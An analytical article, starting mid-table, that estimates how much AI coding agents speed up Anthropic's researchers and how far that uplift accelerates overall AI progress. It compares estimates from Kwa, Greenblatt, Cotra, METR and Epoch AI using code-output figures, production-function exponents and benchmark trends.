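| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

The estimated uplift is higher if less of the code was low-stakes to begin with. A smaller low-stakes share must have sped up more to produce the same total, and the cube-root rule then implies a larger speedup on high-stakes code too. Because that rule is an assumption, the narrow range from 2.33 to 2.66 overstates the precision of the estimate. Kwa also considers a more extreme case, in which AI speeds up a small low-stakes part more than 20-fold and barely helps with anything else, but thinks it unlikely because people at Anthropic now write very little code by hand.

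### Wordier code

All of these results rest on the assumption that a line of code from 2026 is as useful as one from before 2025. In the basic calculation, uplift falls below 2 only if useful code output grew less than fourfold, which would require about half of today's code to be padding or nearly worthless.

AI may well write more lines than a person would for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and Kwa calculates that they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with it. A rough central estimate is 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer for the same job by that factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

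The trial used much older models, and Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of the company's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose another 3.2-fold, though newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. Even if all of the first rise was padding, the second would give an uplift of 1.8 by the basic calculation. But people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and padding could then keep growing even if the models' style stayed the same.

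Readers of Kwa's note thought wordiness in AI-written code was a serious problem. One guessed that AI writes 25 to 66% more lines for the same function, or 50 to 100% more counting agent instruction files and tests that nobody would have written by hand. This reader expected people to tidy production code but not research code.

### Code that adds little to research

Before Kwa's note, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive. AI makes very low-value code easy to produce, so people produce a lot of it. This surprised one reader, because Redwood Research counted only code that people commit to the relevant repositories, which should exclude some of the least useful work.

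METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

Such code must have some value if people use their time sensibly. Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting an agent to produce something that would have taken 25 hours by hand. It must be worth at least an hour of her ordinary work, or she would have done that instead. Each of the 25 hours is then worth at least 4% as much as an ordinary hour of coding. That minimum is very low, and most of an eightfold rise could be code worth little more than that.

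Useful code may also have little to do with research. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they did not make models improve any faster. One reader suspected that most of Anthropic's new code similarly went into products that win market share. Claude Code is a partial exception, since Anthropic's researchers use it.

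The count of merged code also leaves out researchers' throwaway scripts. If AI has sped up the writing of those scripts more than that of production code, the eightfold figure could understate the gain in research. Anthropic hasn't published separate figures for researchers and product engineers, so the direction of this error is unclear.

The number of contributors is a smaller worry. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Sales staff who try coding with an agent would lower the average, while occasional contributors who stop coding would raise it. Kwa thinks neither has changed the result much.

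### Whether researchers divide their time well

The close agreement between elasticities depends on the assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa calls this assumption somewhat dubious, because coding with AI is often fun and people may do too much of it. Kwa infers from the large amount of code that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work, but a reader pointed out that someone who already believed it was a poor substitute would instead infer that people were wasting time on it.

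The uplift estimate can depend heavily on whether the researcher now spends less time coding. With an elasticity of 0.5, the model's uplift of 2.75 depends on the assumption that she has cut her coding from 20 hours to 7. If she still codes for 20 hours and writes eight times as much code, the same production function gives an uplift of 1.78, because she has far more code than she can use and no more time to think about it. Anthropic could largely settle which case applies by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding.

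More code can also create other kinds of work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it. Kwa calls it pessimistic to assume that AI gives no help with other work, but that assumption could be optimistic for someone who spends her extra hours reviewing the agents' code.

A developer who replied to Kwa described a similar limit. The developer's team could test more product ideas than before, but it mainly lacked good ideas, and AI had not helped it come up with those any faster.

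### Kwa's estimate and the disagreement within METR

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. If AI also made their other work 1.3 times as fast, the result of the basic calculation would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa thinks overall AI progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5, so the estimate of 2.5 is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it was well short of a doubling.

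Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is nearer 2.5 times. The basic calculation then gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate for April. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

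Modest assumptions about the code's wordiness and value can therefore move the estimate from Kwa's to Greenblatt's. Code output makes an uplift near 1 hard to believe, but it doesn't settle the choice between 1.6 and 2.5. Kokotajlo's August figure of 2 for coding uplift also requires discounting Anthropic's code heavily, because someone who coded twice as fast and gave up all other work would still write only four times as much as before.

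The staff's answers fit Kwa's model better than they first appear to. In the first quarter of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times the old level, the basic calculation gives a researcher uplift of 2.4. It also implies that the new mix of work would have taken 3.4 times as long by hand, which is close to the factor of 4 that staff reported in March. This supports METR's guess that staff were comparing their new work with doing the same work by hand. The match doesn't show that the additional work was as valuable as the model assumes.

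Epoch AI measured output in a way that depends less on the number of lines of code. It asked three language models to estimate how long each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would take an experienced engineer without AI, and told them to judge difficulty as well as size. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output estimated at more than 24 hours of such work rose from 1% in late 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

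That is a sharp rise, but on 75% of the days in that quarter, contributors still produced less than 12 hours' worth. An engineer who used to code for four hours a day and now produced eight times as much would average 32 hours' worth a day. The companies differ, a few very productive days can raise an average a lot, and Codex contributors also do work outside the public repository. Even so, the result fits a real increase well below eightfold better than an eightfold one.

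One reply to Kwa estimated that the wordiness factor is probably between 1.25 and 2.5 and proposed an easy way to narrow that range. Anthropic could take large samples of human and AI code, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much remains. Other models could then judge how much of the remaining code was useful. Nobody has published such a result.

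## How far faster researchers speed up AI progress

Published estimates of the researcher uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress range from about 3.5 to about 40, proportionally a wider range than the estimates of uplift itself. People who agree on how fast researchers now work could therefore still disagree about how fast AI is improving.

| Source | Uplift needed for a doubling | What accounts for the figure |
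|---|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 | Doubles software progress only |
| Redwood Research | about 5.3 | Doubles overall progress, including the part from larger training runs |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 | A similar but more detailed calculation with somewhat different constants |
| Cotra | about 10 | Allows for ideas getting harder to find after months of faster progress |
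| Anthropic | about 40 | Ten times the 4 that staff reported, from an unpublished calculation |

All of these forecasters except Anthropic, whose method is secret, use roughly the same calculation. They first estimate how much software progress speeds up when researchers work faster, and then how much that speeds up AI progress as a whole.

### From researchers to software

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research starts from an easy case. If a lab's researchers worked four times as fast and the lab also had four times the experiment compute, its algorithms should improve four times as fast. If only one of the two increases, the lab gets part of that gain. He guesses that labour matters slightly more than compute:

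software speedup = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *U* is the researcher uplift, and *C* is the lab's experiment compute divided by what it would have without AI help. The exponents add up to 1, so raising both inputs fourfold gives a speedup of exactly 4. Faster researchers don't bring any chips with them, so *C* is normally 1 and the formula becomes

software speedup = *U*^0.55.

Doubling the researchers' speed makes software improve 1.46 times as fast, and doubling it again multiplies that by another 1.46.

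Ordinary growth in compute doesn't change *C*. A lab that triples its chips every year would presumably have bought most of them even without coding agents, so those chips appear on both sides of the comparison.

The easy case is slightly oversimplified. With four times as many chips, a lab can run four times as many experiments at once, but each experiment still takes about as long. Greenblatt ignores this because he doubts it makes much difference in practice.

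The formula also applies to how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, a lab that doubled its research staff would have an uplift of only about 1.4, and its software would improve 1.21 times as fast as before. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic the speedup it now seems to have.

### From software to AI progress as a whole

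AI also improves because labs spend more computation on training it, and faster researchers don't speed that up. If *s* is the share of progress that normally comes from software, then

overall speedup = 1 + *s* × (software speedup − 1).

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put this share at perhaps 60% or 80%. With a middle value of 0.7, his uplift of 1.55 for Mythos Preview works out as follows:

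- The software speedup is 1.55^0.55, or 1.27.
- The overall speedup is 1 + 0.7 × 0.27, or 1.19.

That is very close to the 1.2 he published, but the match doesn't test the formula, because he chose the uplift, the exponents and the share himself.

Kwa uses the same exponents but calculates only the effect on software progress. In Kwa's note, an uplift of 3.52 doubles "R&D speedup", which Kwa compares with Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress. But training compute would still grow at its old rate, so an uplift of 3.52 would make overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.

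This gap is fairly large in practice. Kwa thought that the doubling could come within about a year, and that an uplift of 3.5 would essentially require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. An uplift of 5 would require AI to do even more of the coding, or to help substantially with the rest of a researcher's job.

### The published uplifts on one scale

The table applies both steps to four published uplifts: Greenblatt's estimate, Kwa's estimate from code output, the median from Anthropic's March poll, and the informal reports from Anthropic's staff in October. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption, and the range of exponents is what Greenblatt finds at least somewhat plausible.

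| Researcher uplift | Software speedup | Overall speedup (*s* = 0.7) | If *s* is 0.6 to 0.8 | If the labour exponent is 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55, Greenblatt | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.16 to 1.22 | 1.10 to 1.25 |
| 2.5, Kwa | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.39 to 1.52 | 1.22 to 1.63 |
| 4, Anthropic staff in March | 2.14 | 1.80 | 1.69 to 1.91 | 1.36 to 2.15 |
| 12, Anthropic staff in October | 3.92 | 3.05 | 2.75 to 3.34 | 1.78 to 4.29 |

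The highest uplift is 7.7 times the lowest, but the highest overall speedup is only 2.6 times the lowest. On a logarithmic scale, the spread in overall speedup is a bit less than half the spread in uplift.

Some of the remaining difference between the estimates reflects timing rather than disagreement, because they cover different months and uplift was probably rising. Greenblatt's uplift estimate of 1.55 and the staff's estimate of 4 are the best pair to compare, since both describe Mythos Preview. They differ by a factor of 2.6, but the corresponding overall speedups differ by a factor of only 1.5.

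Comparing the speedups directly makes the two estimates look closer than they are, because each speedup includes the progress the lab would have made without AI. AI adds 19% to the rate of progress with Greenblatt's uplift and 80% with the staff's, which is more than four times as much. Before the conversion, the gains differed by a factor of 5.5. So the conversion explains how a lab can report an uplift of 4 without AI progress being close to four times as fast, but it does little to settle who was right about Mythos Preview.

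Kwa's figure of 2.5 gives an overall speedup of 1.46, close to the 1.5 or more that Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's September system card. The two speedups are for different months, so they may agree partly by chance.

The figure of 12 is harder to believe. It would make AI progress about three times as fast as it would be without AI, whereas METR judged that progress from all causes was about twice as fast as before. The staff may have overstated their uplift. Labour may also matter less than Greenblatt thinks, since an exponent of 0.36 instead of 0.55 would turn 12 into an overall speedup of 2. Or progress without AI may have slowed by now, which is part of Cotra's argument.

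### Working back from a doubling

Cotra calculates in the other direction, estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if better software is making its AI improve about twice as fast.

For overall AI progress to go twice as fast, software has to improve more than twice as fast, because training compute is still growing at the old rate. Solving the formula for the overall speedup gives a required software speedup of 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of progress that software normally supplies. That is 2.5 if the share is two thirds and 3 if it is half, which matches Cotra's first range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

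To convert the software speedup into the researchers' speedup, Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important. That gives an exponent of 0.5, so the researchers' speedup is the square of the software speedup, or between 4 and 9. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would be between 3.5 and 7.4, so the choice of exponent doesn't matter much here.

Cotra raises the final estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Labs used to keep progress steady despite this by adding people and chips every year. When AI speeds up progress, a lab uses up its easy ideas faster but still hires at about the old rate. If its compute doesn't grow faster either, AI has to make up a shortfall that gets bigger every month.

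Suppose a lab has always needed 1.5 times as much research effort (labour and compute combined, as in Greenblatt's formula) each year to keep software improving at a constant pace, and growth in staff and compute has supplied exactly that. If AI then doubles the pace of overall progress and *s* is 0.7, software has to improve 2.43 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.

After six months, the lab has made nearly 15 months' worth of software progress at the old pace, and finding the next improvement takes 1.64 times as much effort as it did at the start. The usual growth in staff and compute provides a factor of 1.22, so keeping up the faster pace requires a further factor of 1.34 from AI. Because faster researchers add to effort only in proportion to *U*^0.55, uplift has to rise by a factor of 1.7, from 5 to about 8.5. After a full year, it has to be about 14 to maintain the same pace.

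Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3 as the uplift needed to double progress at a given moment. Cotra estimates that a lab needs an uplift of 10 after several months at that pace, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The baselines differ too. After six months in the example, the lab's software is improving 3.2 times as fast as it would if the lab lost its AI that day, but only 2.4 times as fast as it was at the start, because without AI the pace would have fallen to three quarters of the original. An index of model capabilities would reflect the 2.4-fold increase, while staff who imagined losing their AI would be estimating something closer to the 3.2-fold difference.

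The 1.5 is invented, and the real figure could be higher. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year, as labs do now, raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year even without new staff. If labs had needed to double their effort every year, the lab in the example would need an uplift of about 12 after six months instead of 8.5. Cotra's 10 is a reasonable guess, but it depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find and when AI began to make a large difference.

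### What the exponents rest on

Greenblatt's exponents are judgements, not measurements. With a labour exponent of 0.7, an uplift of 3.6 would double overall progress, but with an exponent of 0.3, doubling it would take an uplift of about 19. The choice of exponent therefore matters about as much as the whole disagreement over present uplift.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine having abundant research labour and to estimate how much sooner they would see the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years. Most said the main limit would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already backlogged waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

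These answers suggest a low labour exponent, at least when labour is very plentiful. They are weaker evidence about a lab whose researchers work 1.5 or 4 times as fast. A lab with a backlog of experiments can still gain from better ideas about which to run next, or from catching a bug before it wastes a week of computing.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI could do AI research by itself, software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, a list of specific ways in which such AI would help, and a simple formula like Greenblatt's. With Greenblatt's exponent, a software speedup of 8 would require an uplift of about 44, and he doesn't trust the formula much beyond 30.

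The leading labs' spending gives another hint about the labour exponent. With a formula like this one, a company that spends its research budget well should divide it between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. These labs spend more on compute than on researchers, which suggests a labour exponent below one half. But this inference holds only if a lab can buy as much of each as it wants at the going price. Few people can do this research well, so salaries may be a poor measure of what another hour of their work is worth.

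The software share is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, some "software" progress depends on growth in training compute or spending on data, and faster researchers would speed up less of it.

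The value of *s* matters less than the labour exponent. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 only lowers the uplift needed for a doubling from about 6 to 4.4.

### How compute could become a tighter limit

Greenblatt's formula allows labour to keep making up for a shortage of compute, however fast the researchers become. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the more general CES function to labour and compute. Greenblatt's formula is the case where the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the software speedup becomes

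1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ *U* + 0.45).

At an uplift of 1.55, this lowers the overall speedup only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.17. At an uplift of 4, the speedup falls from 1.80 to 1.49, and at 12 it falls from 3.05 to 1.71. Even infinitely fast researchers would make software progress only 2.2 times as fast and overall progress less than 1.9 times as fast.

The small speedups of early 2026 are therefore almost no evidence of whether limited compute will prevent larger ones. Someone could agree with Greenblatt about Mythos Preview and still think an intelligence explosion is impossible without far more chips.

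There is a decent argument against such a tight limit. Labs' compute has grown much faster than their research staff for years. If the two were poor substitutes and roughly balanced a few years ago, labs should now have far more compute than their researchers can use, and compute should be a shrinking share of their budgets. That doesn't seem to be happening. Greenblatt also thinks the truth is closer to his simpler formula.

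Agents can also tighten the limit by using chips that would otherwise run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* counts the compute that runs AI researchers separately from the compute that runs experiments. If agents took over a fifth of the experiment chips, *C* would fall to 0.8. An uplift of 1.55 would then speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.11 instead of 1.19, unless the 1.55 estimate already accounted for the chips agents use.

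A lab short of compute for experiments can still speed up its progress by choosing different research. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as this compute runs short, but its model also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips. Lifland adds that a lab with a vast supply of labour could switch to questions that need less compute, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

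The lab can also move more compute to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion, since researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. If *C* rises as much as *U*, the software speedup equals *U*. An uplift of 2.4 with 2.4 times as much research compute would then double overall progress. Without the extra compute, the uplift would have to reach 5. So if Anthropic shifted compute towards research, Cotra's method overestimates how much faster its researchers have become.

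Kwa argues that ordinary growth in compute also speeds up research, so the situation could be alarming well before a lab reached a threshold that counts only AI's contribution. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would grow about 5.1-fold by Greenblatt's exponents, and AI's help would account for only a factor of two. Progress would speed up by less than 5.1 times, because ideas would have become harder to find.

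Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. A series of such snapshots could show whether research compute has grown along with uplift.

### Why Anthropic's figure is so much higher

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote only that doubling the pace of AI progress would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than its staff's 4x. It explained that gains on individual tasks don't carry over fully to research progress, and that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic said it had estimated how strongly progress responds to researchers' output but didn't publish the estimate.

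If researcher uplifts of 4 and 40 are both true, the labour exponent must be about 0.24, which is below the range Greenblatt finds plausible. At that exponent, doubling every researcher's speed would make software improve only 18% faster, and an uplift of 4 would make overall progress 1.28 times as fast.

Greenblatt's original weights give the same 40 if compute is a tighter limit, with σ at about 0.54. An uplift of 4 would then speed up overall progress by a larger 1.53 times, but infinitely fast researchers would speed it up only 2.1 times. A company that believed this would have much less reason to worry about a feedback loop in AI research, so Anthropic probably did not have this in mind.

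It seems more likely that the 4 was never meant as a researcher uplift, since Anthropic's explanation refers to "productivity uplift on individual tasks". If the true uplift is Greenblatt's 1.55 when staff answer 4, an answer of 40 would correspond to a true uplift of between 3 and 8, depending on whether the overstatement grows with the answers. By Greenblatt's conversion, doubling the pace of AI progress takes an uplift of about 5, which is in the middle of that range. Anthropic and Greenblatt may therefore hardly disagree about the conversion.

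Part of the gap could also arise because new ideas get harder to find. The card says that returns to research effort diminish over time, and a lab would have to keep up the doubled pace for a whole year to make two years of progress in one. In the example above, uplift had to reach 14 by the end of the year. If keeping a constant pace required effort to double each year, instead of growing by a factor of 1.5, uplift would have to reach 30. Neither number is far from 40, given how loosely Anthropic phrased its estimate.

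Events since April make 40, taken literally, look too high. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, yet in October staff still reported an average of only 12. Anthropic's April figure could still be right if something other than faster researchers produced much of the additional progress.

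## Whether AI is the cause of the faster progress

METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but an earlier acceleration of the same size had a different cause. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, or about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR later found the same ratio in Anthropic's internal scores. AI was giving researchers little help in 2024. The median answer in the AI Futures Project's survey that winter was a speedup of 1.2, which would explain less than a quarter of the increase.

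Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and to labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. The dates match only roughly, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024. The acceleration also probably looks larger than it was because progress had been slow beforehand. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by less than a point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

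In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores and checked how well each predicted later models' scores. Two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single change in training methods can therefore produce both a jump and a steeper trend. Anthropic's 2026 scores roughly follow the same pattern.

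### What the public trends show

Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, up from the previous record of 169. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but call it "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score about a week later, so the result is probably not specific to one company's model.

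Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough pace ratio for the past year.

| Scores compared | Earlier pace | Latest pace | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from any lab, up to November 2026 | 13 points a year | 20 points a year | 1.6 |
| Best from any lab, up to late September 2026 | 13 points a year | 17 points a year | 1.4 |
| Best from Anthropic, up to November 2026 | 14 points a year | 25 points a year | 1.7 |

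The earlier pace covers late 2024 to November 2025, and the latest pace is measured from then on. Each is based on only two models, and Epoch AI has since changed its method, which moved scores by about a point on average. Ending the data six weeks earlier lowers the ratio between the two paces from 1.6 to 1.4. The public index still suggests a second acceleration, but much of the evidence is only a few weeks old.

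METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a different result. METR (2026) estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace picked up toward the end of that period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used METR's revised tasks and calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025.

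*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On this measure, the pace roughly doubled by 2025 and has hardly changed since.

If AI had doubled the pace again over the past year, and time horizons had responded in proportion, their doubling time should have fallen towards 1.8 months, though this might take a while to show because a doubling time is an average over many models. A speedup of 1.2 times would be much harder to see. It would shorten the doubling time only to 3 months and raise the ECI trend from 14 points a year to 17. After a full year, that three-point difference would be smaller than the seven-point width of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini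 3 Pro, the leading model of November 2025.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people probably don't hide a doubling in the pace of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those estimates, and the time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It did not test for one possible bias. If METR timed its hardest tasks with more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would look too slow.

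Doubling the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used data from 228 tasks and 26 models, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so the easier increase came before then. The acceleration since 2024 is larger when measured by difficulty than when measured by doubling times.

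A steady trend doesn't rule out that AI is helping, because its help may be making up for easy gains running out. The public trends would look the same if AI did nothing and the old methods kept working.

### Whether the Mythos jump was temporary

Todd analysed the jump in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview was the only model clearly above Anthropic's old trend. He considered four explanations. First, Anthropic might have been catching up, or the score might be a fluke. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, bringing forward gains it would otherwise have made later. Third, models might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that make ever longer tasks possible. Fourth, AI might have tripled the pace of Anthropic's research. He thought the first two most plausible and the fourth unlikely, because researcher uplift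 was too small.

Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, so Todd thought it was probably about five times as large. Outsiders had converted Anthropic's internal score to the public scale and got about 161, close to the industry trend. Todd thought the two indexes disagreed because they contained different benchmarks, but a reader pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's own data. If so, the score was high by Anthropic's standards but ordinary for a leading lab, as would be expected if Anthropic were catching up.

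Another reader doubted the third explanation because a junior developer who can finish tasks lasting several weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at planning a project that lasts years.

Todd listed several things to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on Anthropic's old trend, so at first the jump looked temporary. Todd also hoped that time horizons would help. The internal index suggested a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but when METR added an early version of the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

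The public record then stayed close to the old pace of 14 points a year for months. At that pace, it would have risen from 161 in April to about 168 by late September, when it was actually 169. It would have reached 169 by 9 November, five points below Fable 5.2's score.

Anthropic's internal scores are harder to reconcile with a temporary jump. In April, one of the lines Anthropic fitted, with the change placed at Opus 4.5, rose by 28.8 points a year. By autumn METR had several more models to fit, and its line rose by 29 points a year. If Anthropic's progress had returned to about 15 points a year after the jump, the later models would have made METR's line less steep. Todd's favoured explanations may well account for much of the jump, but they don't explain why the faster progress continued.

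### The rival causes

More training compute could explain an acceleration only if compute started growing faster, because steady growth in compute produces a steady trend. Worldwide, compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. But a single lab can still put an unusually large share of its chips into one model, and Google DeepMind credited compute for part of its own above-trend result.

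METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic. dprkay first took this to mean that a larger training run couldn't have caused a jump in progress, but later thought it might apply only to the steeper slope. Compute may well explain the jump at Mythos Preview, then, but it probably doesn't explain the pace of progress since.

Pretraining one larger model could also raise scores for months afterwards, because a lab can train smaller models on its outputs. dprkay finds that Anthropic's smaller Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models seem to be catching up, and while they do, a one-off gain from a good training run can look like a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

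This explains only part of the faster progress, because Opus 5.5 has already nearly caught up with the Mythos line and the larger models have kept improving. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, inferred from a graph Anthropic published in December that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If that is right, any gains Mythos 5 made over Mythos Preview came from later training.

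**Reinforcement learning scaled up from a low base.** When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a lab's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total compute. *METR Time Horizons* argued from this that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027. dprkay thinks the share is now so high that labs may be unable to double it again.

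Reinforcement learning is the most plausible explanation for the fast trend up to 2025, although Greenblatt noted at the time that large increases in it had brought no very large jumps. It also fits where the gains are, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth metric, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

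METR's newer tests show a similar pattern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But uneven gains are weak evidence that AI isn't helping. Researchers with fast coding agents can build more training tasks with checkable answers, and AI's help would then also produce gains mainly on tasks of that kind.

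It is harder to tell why the predicted slowdown has not appeared. If reinforcement learning drove the fast trend and is now contributing less, something else has taken its place, and AI's help is an obvious candidate. But the forecast allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so reinforcement learning may have kept producing large gains for longer than the forecaster expected.

Some of the faster progress may reflect tuning to benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

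These results show that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. But tuning for benchmarks could explain an acceleration only if it were increasing, since a constant amount would raise every score without changing the pace. Naam's comparison is some evidence of a growing gap, but it covers only a few months at one company. Tuning could also explain why METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included, but only if other companies do more of it than Anthropic.

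Labs have also been hiring. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor. Another researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't rule it out.

### Why public and internal models give different answers

Labs use new models before they release them, and they don't release all of them. In a thread, Seth Lifland gives the AECI score of an unreleased Anthropic model as 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, that gap is nearly three months of progress. Public scores therefore show a change in pace late, and perhaps only as an occasional jump when a company releases a much better model.

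A constant delay before release would change when a shift in the public trend's slope appears, but not the slope in the long run. Recently, however, the delay has varied a lot. A company may hold back its best model for safety reasons and release a smaller one, as Anthropic did in the spring, which makes the public trend look slower than the underlying research. When the company later releases something close to its best model, the public trend looks faster.

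The public record also combines all the labs. In November 2025, Anthropic's best model was about four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A year later Anthropic had the highest score, so about four of the 24 points it gained came from catching up with Google. An index of Anthropic's models alone includes those four points as acceleration, but the public record excludes them. Internal scores are therefore better evidence of what is happening at Anthropic now, and the public record is a better check on whether the whole field has sped up.

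Neither shows whether AI caused the faster progress. A lab's own records might, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued fast pace.

### What would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different for the coming year.

| Main cause | Best scores | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Growing help from AI | Each half-year brings more progress than the last | Software gets more efficient faster, even at labs whose compute and staff grow at their usual rates |
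| Larger training runs | A jump with each much larger model, then the old pace | Models that cost more to train and run |
| A one-off gain from Mythos | A return to about 14 points a year | Smaller models catch up with the larger ones, then slow down |
| Reinforcement learning from a low base | A gradual slowdown | The slowdown appears first in coding and mathematics |
| Tuning to benchmarks | A fast rise continues | Tests on real work improve much more slowly |

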